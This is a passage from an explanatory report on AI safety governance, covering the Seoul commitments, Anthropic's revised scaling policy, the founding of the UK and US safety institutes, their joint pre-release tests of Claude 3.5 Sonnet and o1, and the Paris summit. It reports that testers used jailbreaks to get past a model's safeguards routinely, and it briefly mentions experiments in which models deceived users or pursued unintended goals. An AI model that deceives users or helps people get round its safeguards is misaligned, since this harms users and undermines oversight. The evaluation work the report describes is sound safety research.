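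These grades measure what companies wrote, not whether they complied with their commitments, so a careful company with a thin document scores badly. The signatories never promised to match a nuclear operator, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. The ranking also depends on the method: Meta came out one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, where they work, had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company in third place. The low scores are still informative, because the 51% came entirely from commitments that some company had already made.

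xAI provides the clearest evidence of a company falling short in practice. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (the usual summary of test results), although it had committed to share such results. According to Stelling and colleagues, the model's scores on cyber tests exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly, and the reviewers found no clear justification.

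Some of the commitments companies made in Seoul are no longer voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate their own framework, which also gives them a reason to promise less. The EU asks companies that sign its code of practice for a similar document. The Seoul commitments were not legally binding, but they helped establish the kind of document that lawmakers now require.

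### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had published the first of these policies in September 2023, before either summit. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy tied each level of capability to required precautions, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

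Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The new version contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, risk reports with provision for external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic (2026) said that the revision resulted from more than two years' experience with the policy and would make the company's decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation when speaking to the press. This competition is between companies rather than states. The argument is that if one careful developer stops, the others will still build dangerous models, and the careful developer will lose its influence over how people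 build them.

The compliance record partly supports this argument, because most Seoul signatories never made a full written commitment to stop. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's closest rivals, had made one. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on doubting that they would have kept their commitments, and its own decision gives them more reason to doubt each other.

Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, responded to the question of whether the company had broken a promise by saying it had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer conceded that readers could easily have thought the commitments were more binding. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders did think so, and that some concluded that safety commitments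 from AI companies are worthless.

The Seoul text supports Anthropic's position here. The signatories agreed that their approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", might evolve, provided that they explained the changes publicly. Those paragraphs include the promise, in paragraph IV, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the threshold. A company can therefore withdraw even that promise by publishing its reasons, which Anthropic did and xAI apparently did not.

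## How safety institutes were founded and joined in a network, 2023 to 2024

The Seoul commitments left companies to judge whether their models had crossed a threshold. But by May 2024 several governments had set up, or were about to set up, their own bodies to test frontier models.

### The British taskforce and the American institute

The British institute is the oldest. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces it to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023, renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, so Britain made the decision before the Bletchley summit and used the summit to publicise it. The institute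 launched on 2 November, the summit's second day, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* already listed the United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind as partners.

The taskforce had also been looking for new uses of AI in public services and ways to strengthen British capabilities. The science ministry (DSIT) kept those two jobs and gave the institute only the safety research and testing, according to the founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute planned to evaluate abilities that help malicious users, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control.

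DSIT defined AI safety as preventing harm of any kind, "deliberate or accidental", and AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack. It put both within the institute's scope. In a separate paragraph on national security, DSIT said the institute would draw on experts from defence and intelligence. It also argued that only governments can run tests related to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. This was one of its main reasons for having a state institute.

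The American institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI, although the White House announced it during the summit. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) dates the institute's launch to February 2024.

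No law established the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). On 21 October 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to authorise it before the end of the year, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The institute tested companies' products but could not block a release, and an earlier industry letter had argued that its voluntary standards would make customers less wary of adopting AI. Donald Trump won the presidential election two weeks after the companies' request. Without a law authorising the institute, his administration could reshape it without asking Congress.

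### The bodies that followed

Japan set up its institute in February 2024, under a government science council, after leading the G7's Hiroshima process the year before. Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre, which it had funded since 2022, to serve as its institute. Canada announced money for an institute in April 2024, and South Korea announced its plans at the Seoul summit. In France, two public research institutions, LNE and Inria, agreed in May to develop tests for general-purpose models, though the government had not yet named their programme as its official institute. The European Union created its AI Office as part of its work on the AI Act, which had begun in 2021, and would probably have done so without the Bletchley summit.

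No summit declaration required a government to found a safety institute, and most decisions to found one originated in domestic measures such as an executive order, a budget or a law. The summits mainly gave governments an occasion to announce what they had decided, and perhaps a reason to decide sooner. The summits may have had more influence on the institutes' design. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave" and write that the process leading to Bletchley heavily influenced all three.

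The table below compares these bodies as they stood in 2024. Most of it comes from Araujo and colleagues, who give staff numbers only for Britain and the United States.

| Body | Legal status | Budget and staff | Powers over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Part of the science ministry | £100 million; dozens of researchers | None |
| US AI Safety Institute | Part of NIST, without authorisation from Congress | $10 million for 2024/25; about a dozen staff | None |
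| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Under a government science council | Unclear | None |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act | €46.5 million to set it up | Regulates the EU's AI market |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | Existing government body with a new role | $37 million in 2022; later funding unclear | None reported |
| Canada's institute | Announced, with few details | C$50 million | None reported |
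| France's evaluation programme | Partnership of two public research institutions | Unclear | None reported |
| South Korea's institute | Announced at the Seoul summit | $1.8 million a year for research on synthetic content | None reported |

Araujo and colleagues' figure for Britain, £100 million until 2030, is probably too low, because DSIT promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute needed it. The website veda.ng cites a CSIS estimate of about £50 million a year, compared with around $10 million for most of the other institutes. By either figure, Britain spent more than the United States, where most of the frontier developers are.

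The EU's AI Office was the only body with real legal authority, but according to veda.ng, its powers to inspect and fine companies took effect only on 2 August 2026. In 2024 its most pressing task was to prepare codes of practice for developers of the largest models by May 2025. CSIS thought the office might draw on the other institutes' work to meet that deadline, in which case methods developed by institutes without such authority could support binding rules.

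### How the institutes got access to models

The first-wave institutes could test an unreleased model only if its developer let them. DSIT acknowledged in 2023 that its institute's work "will depend on access to frontier AI systems". Companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and DSIT said it would ask them to extend the promise to the institute. The Politico report from April 2024 suggests this was slow to happen, although UK AISI described "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing before release.

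Access can also be too shallow to be useful. Anthropic let the British institute test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's wording that the testers had received only the most basic access. Anthropic's staff had techniques, which they described as internal, for getting the model to answer questions it would normally refuse. A tester without such techniques may see only refusals and learn little about what the model could do, while users will have months to find a way around those refusals. The post's inference is plausible, but it relies on what Anthropic left out of a short document.

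In August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. These set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release and, in collaboration with its British counterpart, give the companies feedback on safety. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on testing, but in August NIST had announced agreements with only two.

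### What the joint tests measured

On 19 November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. On 18 December, they published a test of o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. Each time, they had a "limited period" with the model before its release. They ran separate tests and compared their findings.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the procedure in their technical report on Sonnet. Staff first ran the model on practice tasks and checked its output by hand for faults in the set-up that might be limiting its performance. They corrected the prompts and the test environment, then ran the full set of tasks. They did this because users will learn to get more out of a model over time, so a poorly set-up test would understate its abilities. They still expected users to find techniques that the staff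 had missed.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, using software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. At each step, the testers' program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the program ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. In the American hacking tests of o1, an attempt failed if the model had not found the solution within 100 messages.

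These are the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, with the best score among the comparison models in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| American: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| British: hacking at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
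| American: improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| British: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| British: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American hacking challenges (32.5%), while the best comparison model solved 14. The standard error of such a score is about seven percentage points by the institutes' formula. o1's clearest new ability was in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no comparison model had solved. Even that result depends on the scoring method. Testers counted a challenge as solved if o1 succeeded in any of ten attempts, which gave it a score of 45%. Its average on a single attempt was 35%.

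Some figures are also hard to reconcile. The technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives the model's apprentice-level score as 46%, equal to that of the best comparison model, but the NIST summary gives 36%. Sonnet averaged 57% on the machine-learning tasks in November. In December it was listed among the comparison models, but the best of them averaged 49%. The testers had either changed something or left Sonnet out of that comparison.

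In biology, the American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research, for which PhD-level experts had set a benchmark score. Sonnet on its own did significantly worse than the experts in every category except reading tables from papers. With access to bioinformatics software, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the Center for AI Policy presented the results as alarming. The result with software matters because anyone misusing the model could give it the same tools. But the test did not compare novices with and without the model, so it did not measure uplift, and answering research questions is very different from making a weapon. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

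The testers' most worrying finding about Sonnet was that its safeguards were weak. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute also used jailbreaks of its own and found that users could "routinely" get round the safeguards. Both noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. They did not publish a safeguards test for o1, and the version they received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned to add before release.

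These tests covered only part of what DSIT had planned to evaluate a year earlier. The institutes published nothing on societal effects. On loss of control, they tested whether a model could help build better AI, which DSIT had included under that heading, but did not report on deception, self-replication or resistance to human intervention. Before either institute dropped "safety" from its name, their published work already concentrated on capabilities that a hostile user might exploit.

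### What happened to the results

The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before the companies released the models. Neither institute said whether the companies should release them. In both technical reports, the institutes warned against treating the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". This was consistent with DSIT's position in 2023 that its institute would not be responsible for release decisions. The institutes published their findings on Sonnet four weeks after the model came out, and those on o1 about two weeks after.

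Each company used its own rules to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI (2024) stated in its system card for o1 that it could deploy a model only if it scored the model's risk "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. Anthropic's standard was ASL-2, a safety level in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, Expands AI with 'Computer Use'* (2024) reported that the joint testing was meant to ensure that Sonnet met this standard. That description gives the tests more weight than the institutes claimed for them, and a company could benefit from the confusion.

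CSIS had hoped for tests more like the crash tests of America's highway safety agency, which rates cars out of five stars. Companies could then tell customers that a model had passed, and compete on safety. That would require a pass mark, which DSIT had ruled out. The jailbreak results also suggest that few models of the time would have earned a good rating for their safeguards.

Institutes that depend on companies for access may also find it harder to stay impartial, a criticism of the first wave that Araujo and colleagues report. Compulsory testing would largely remove this problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supported it at the San Francisco meeting but cautioned that governments would need to be "really careful" about how they did it. A week later, however, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that Britain appeared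 to be leaning away from requiring developers to submit models for testing.

### The Network's launch in San Francisco

The institutes began by cooperating in pairs. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum in April 2024, the Americans opened a dialogue with the EU's AI Office, and Britain formed partnerships with Canada and France. At the Seoul summit, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced a network of institutes, building on the leaders' Statement of Intent. The network can be traced to a summit more clearly than any other institutional development of this period.

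The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Statement of Intent but did not become members in their own right. Kenya joined although it had not been represented among the leaders at Seoul.

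In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the members as "technical organisations" and named four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing, possibly including joint tests
- guidance, such as shared ways of interpreting test results
- inclusion of countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

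The members qualified each area with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", as at Bletchley. They wrote that they "plan" to do these things, and deferred questions of structure and meeting frequency to the event.

The network launched with more than $11 million from governments and foundations for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated images, audio and text, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. The research concerned child sexual abuse material, fraud and impersonation, which are much closer to the everyday harms that critics had raised at Bletchley than to frontier risk. South Korea pledged the most, $7.2 million over four years, although the $11 million total seems to count only the first year of that pledge. The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency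 and reproducibility.

### Why three institutes got different scores from one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes found it difficult to get reproducible results in the Network's first joint exercise, which they ran in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that all three could access. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that they chose familiar public tests, some of them probably already too easy for the model, because they wanted to compare their methods rather than learn anything new about its safety.

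On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first result was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final result from the text. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

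The second difference came from how the institutes prompted the model, not from an error. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the British institute scored the model at 73.3, Singapore's at 77.5 and the American one at 82.7. The Americans had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent more time refining detailed instructions, while the others gave basic ones. All three scores are valid, but the lower two measure how well the model does with little help, and the highest measures how well it does with a lot. For dangerous capabilities, performance with a lot of help matters more, because a determined attacker will put in the effort.

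That gap of more than nine points for a single model is larger than most of the gaps between different models in the joint tests of Sonnet and o1. If a company or a government sets a threshold as a test score, the choice of tester could decide whether a model crosses it. The three institutes discussed registering their methods before testing and reporting a range of scores instead of one. They could also build on a shared tool, Inspect, which the British institute had released for anyone to use and the Americans were using too.

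The Americans also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and substantially worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, perhaps partly because the worked examples were all in English. A network that includes native speakers could correct for that, which is a good practical reason to have Kenya as a member.

### Why China was not a member

China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but was absent from the Network, which Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* called notable. The American hosts' fact sheet on the launch gave no reason for the absence, so the explanations come from other sources.

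One possible reason China was not a member of the network is that it had no equivalent institute. The Chinese AI Safety Network existed, but Araujo and colleagues found that it had weak links to the government and no website in Chinese, and they could not tell whether its listed projects were really its own. The lack of an institute is a weaker explanation than it seems, because CSIS's timeline includes none for Kenya or Australia either, and both became members.

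Rivalry better explains China's absence from the Network. In a recorded message to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, said that the Chinese Communist Party must not get to "write the rules of the road", as TIME reported. CSIS recommended the Network to American readers partly as a way to extend US leadership and promote US interests, which would be harder with China as a member. Another concern is that details of a test for weapons-related abilities might show a rival state what to look for.

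The main objection to leaving China out is that the risks are global, as the Network's members wrote in their mission statement. Chinese developers were also close to the frontier, but the Network had no link to their government. On the day the meeting opened, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's. The concern about secrecy also doesn't apply to everything the members did. China could have taken part in the Llama exercise without learning anything sensitive, because the exercise used public tests and an open model.

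### TRAINS, the American taskforce on national security

On 20 November, the day the San Francisco meeting opened, US AISI announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its initial members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence
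- the Department of Energy, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency, CISA
- the National Institutes of Health.

US AISI chaired the taskforce. Its members were to develop tests together and assess risks in nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last item goes beyond anything in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations.

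NIST said the taskforce's purpose was to maintain American leadership in AI, which frames AI as a competition, and to prevent adversaries from misusing American innovation, which frames it as a matter of national security. Both framings gained ground after 2025, but they were already present under President Biden. The day before NIST announced the taskforce, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AI that matches or surpasses humans at every mental task.

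Security agencies also helped with the testing. Experts from the NSA and CISA helped the US institute with its cyber tests of o1, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. All four bodies had representatives on the TRAINS taskforce, although NIST did not say that the help came through it.

Britain's original plans for its institute covered bias and other social harms as well as misuse, and the Network's first research funding went to work on synthetic content. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* therefore goes too far in describing the first institutes as centred on national security and democratic values, though the description fits the American institute better by the end of 2024. The Trump administration renamed that institute in June 2025 but kept its TRAINS taskforce, which had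 participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

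## Paris, February 2025: the statement the United States and Britain did not sign

France hosted the third summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, far more than at Bletchley. Fifty-eight countries endorsed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, but the United States and Britain did not.

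### From safety to action

In May 2024, the leaders at Seoul called the next meeting an "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the name months before Donald Trump won the presidential election. That July, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, urged France to show others the value of resisting American and British "securitization" of AI, which means treating it mainly as a security matter. It said France would also have to convince people it wasn't just protecting its own would-be AI champions.

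The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives three aims for the event: wide access to safe and independent AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. The organisers divided the programme into five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Frontier safety, which had been the whole subject of the first summit, was now only part of the "trust in AI" theme. The law firm Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* says that theme aimed to build trust on a scientific consensus about safety and security. The agenda did not mention loss of human control.

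Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that the organisers wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that speakers told delegates from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. This suggests that Bouverot's phrase referred to existential risk, though on its own it could refer to popular ideas about robots.

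People discussed frontier safety in Paris that week, mostly away from the main stage. According to RUSI, organisations hurriedly arranged sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. CSIS counted around 100 side events, some of them about loss of control. Companies that had written safety frameworks to meet the Seoul deadline used the stage to show new products and did not present the frameworks at the summit.

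Investment dominated the main stage. Macron adapted Trump's slogan about oil drilling to "plug, baby, plug", an invitation to build data centres that run on French nuclear power. OpenAI executives told reporters that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built in their countries than in safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

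### The four questions, and what happened to catastrophic risk

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the statement with its list of signatories. Here it is beside the Bletchley Declaration.

| Question | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China |
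| What did they say they would do? | Identify, understand and "as appropriate" act on frontier risks; support a research network | Keep addressing risks to information integrity; continue work on transparency; start a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| Which frontier risks did they name? | Misuse and loss of control, with special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | None |
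| Did they mention security or competition? | Only "cybersecurity" and "food security" | Only "secure"; competition between companies, not states |

Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris. Besides the United States and Britain, those that did not sign were Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, as Wildeford pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*. China, which had endorsed none of the government texts at Seoul, signed in Paris. Seven African countries signed, up from three at Bletchley.

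Governments seem to have settled the text before the summit. EU member states approved it on 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final version was identical to a draft Transformer had leaked the week before.

The statement's commitments are modest, and none has a date. The signatories affirmed six priorities, including access to AI in poorer countries, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, and sustainability. They "recognize the need" to know more about AI's effects on jobs. Two of their promises about their own conduct are to "keep addressing" and to "continue" what they said they were already doing.

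The Paris statement contains no warning like Bletchley's of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It uses the word "risks" once, in the clause on information integrity. The signatories "commend" the two earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but only "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. A commentary by eTrade for all calls this diplomatic wording that stops just short of ignoring the commitments, which is a fair reading of "note". "Commend" is warmer, but praising a past meeting places no obligation on anyone. The ministers at Seoul had hoped to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk by the Paris summit, but the statement contains none.

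The Paris text moved away from both safety and national security, rather than from one to the other. It offered no more to a government worried about terrorists or foreign hackers than to one worried about a model escaping control.

### The American refusal

The US government declined to say why it did not sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cites reports that the US disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best public evidence of the government's thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech on 11 February (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

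Vance argued that AI could bring an industrial revolution comparable to the one that followed the steam engine, but only if innovators take risks, and that heavy rules discourage them from doing so. He said that big established companies are often the ones asking for those rules, so when one of them requests a safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would help the public or the company. His examples of bad rules were European. He said that the Digital Services Act made American firms police opinions and that the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, cost small companies so much that some blocked European users. He added that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies.

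Vance's suspicion of incumbents is reasonable up to a point. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, writing in *Expert Comment*, took it seriously and asked why he did not take it further. Someone worried about a few companies dominating AI should want strong antitrust enforcement, and they doubted that the Trump administration would provide it. The Paris statement lists avoiding market concentration among its priorities, so on this point Vance had a reason to sign. It is also unclear whether the incumbents in Paris were pushing for rules. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Anthropic did want governments to make companies disclose their safety plans, so Vance's suspicion fits some developers better than others.

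Vance said the United States led in AI and intended to stay ahead, and that the most powerful systems would be built there with chips designed and manufactured in America. He put the world's AI spending in 2028 at about $700 billion and expected more than half of it to go to the United States. He said the future would be won with power stations and chip factories, not with "hand-wringing about safety." No summit declaration had presented AI as a race between states in this way, though American officials had used similar language about leadership when they launched the TRAINS taskforce under President Biden.

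Vance said that America wanted partners and invited other countries to follow its approach to regulation, but he warned them against working with authoritarian regimes. He said these regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that the United States would protect its chips and block such efforts. Countries that bought subsidised technology from them, he said, were chaining themselves to an "authoritarian master". He did not name China, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently unsettled American firms with a model that was cheap to train.

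Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He called such weapons dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, then allowed that safety concerns would not all "go out the window". The comparison suits a national security framing because it makes the danger depend on who holds the weapon. Because a sabre does not act on its own, the comparison leaves out loss of control, which the governments at Bletchley had worried about in AI systems.

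Vance and his hosts were closer in their views than the refusal suggests. CSIS thought he plainly agreed with Macron's shift from risk and rights to opportunity and investment. Macron, speaking after Vance had left, said he too wanted to cut red tape, though DW reports that he still thought regulation necessary for trust. The statement contained so little on frontier safety that the United States is unlikely to have refused it mainly for being too cautious about frontier models. The reported objections to its multilateral and social language are a more plausible reason.

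The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of European-style precaution. Vance probably wanted people to take it that way.

### The British refusal

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* adds that Britain signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and that Downing Street denied following the Trump administration. Downing Street said the decision not to sign the statement was about the national interest and the balance between opportunity and security.

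The two countries seem to have refused for opposite reasons. Britain said the statement did too little, while the United States apparently thought it did too much.

Many people doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the statement. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought that refusing to sign put Britain's credibility on safe AI at risk. Tasioulas and his colleagues attributed the decision to strategic alignment with the United States and an existing British preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The timing made that interpretation plausible, because Trump was imposing tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect Britain. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal,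 but partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners, which was the motive Downing Street had denied.

Britain's complaint about national security is stronger than its complaint about governance. The Paris statement contains nothing on weapons, hacking or hostile states. The declaration Britain accepted at Bletchley did not use the phrase "national security" either, but it singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit, so its emphasis on security was hardly an excuse invented to avoid signing. But the Bletchley declaration, which Britain drafted as host, was no clearer on global governance than the Paris statement. Britain could also have signed the non-binding Paris statement and said publicly that it wanted more.

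Ministers had still not explained the decision further by July 2025, when Twycross (2025), a junior minister in the culture department, answered a House of Lords question by repeating the February wording almost exactly. She did not say which national security questions the statement should have addressed or what practical clarity would have looked like. Without those details, it is impossible to tell how far Britain acted for its stated reasons and how far it wanted to avoid taking a different position from the United States, though both could have played a part.

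### The money, and which bodies were new

Most of the money announced around the summit was private. Macron said that France would receive €109 billion for AI infrastructure, which the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* describes as private investment. CSIS expected the money to arrive over several years. The press kit also promoted older spending, including about €2.5 billion that France had put into its AI strategy since 2018 and a €4 billion Microsoft project announced in 2024.

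Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a total of €200 billion for Europe. According to CSIS, €150 billion of it was a pledge from more than 60 European companies and investors, and the Commission's InvestAI initiative added €50 billion, so RUSI overstates the total by calling it an investment fund. The European Policy Centre puts the public share at €58 billion. The pledges may include money that companies would have spent anyway, so the totals are a poor measure of what the summit achieved.

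The clearest new institution was Current AI, a platform for public-interest AI. Under the statement, it was to support shared data, open tools, audits, computing power and training, so that AI development would depend less on a handful of firms. Its backers nevertheless include Google and Salesforce, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Summit*. Public datasets are useful whoever pays for them, but this backing limits how far anyone should expect the project to challenge the largest companies.

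France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union also led a Coalition for Sustainable AI, supported by 11 countries and 37 technology companies. The statement's signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency. They also promised a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, both of which governments had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact.

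One announcement, from China, directly concerned frontier safety. CSIS reports that China had set up a body in response to calls for a Chinese AI safety institute, although it works somewhat differently from the British and American ones.

### Missed chance or correction

People who had wanted Paris to build on Bletchley were furious. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft's silence on catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", Transformer reported. Bengio said the summit had missed the opportunity to make leaders take major risks seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had urged countries not to sign. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that countries stayed out because the text was weak (Davies, 2025, *'Devoid of any meaning'*). This fits the reasons Britain gave, but nothing in Vance's speech suggests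 that the United States would have signed something stronger on safety.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a "missed opportunity", but his complaint was broader. In a statement published by Anthropic, he first called for democracies to lead in AI and stop authoritarian countries from using it for military dominance. He then raised security risks, including weapons misuse and AI systems acting autonomously, and upheaval in the labour market. A leading critic of the summit's neglect of safety was therefore also asking for more competition and more national security on the agenda, which makes him hard to place if safety advocates and supporters of an American lead are treated as separate camps.

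These critics could cite the International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the summit, which discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control at length. Anthropic pointed to its own experiments in which models deceived users or pursued unintended goals after apparently harmless training. Amodei also predicted that AI systems would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. His forecast is weaker evidence than the report, since he builds and sells the technology, but a government could doubt it and still think the subject deserved a prominent place at the summit.

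Others were glad that the summit had changed the subject. Tasioulas and his colleagues welcomed the move from existential threats to human rights, sustainability, inclusion and work. An essay in Tech Policy Press argued that politicians in 2023 had been embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears but afraid to dismiss them, and had adopted "AI safety" as a conveniently elastic term. The term is elastic, but this is a poor description of the safety institutes' work. They had found problems in existing systems, including that users could routinely get past the safeguards on a commercial model.

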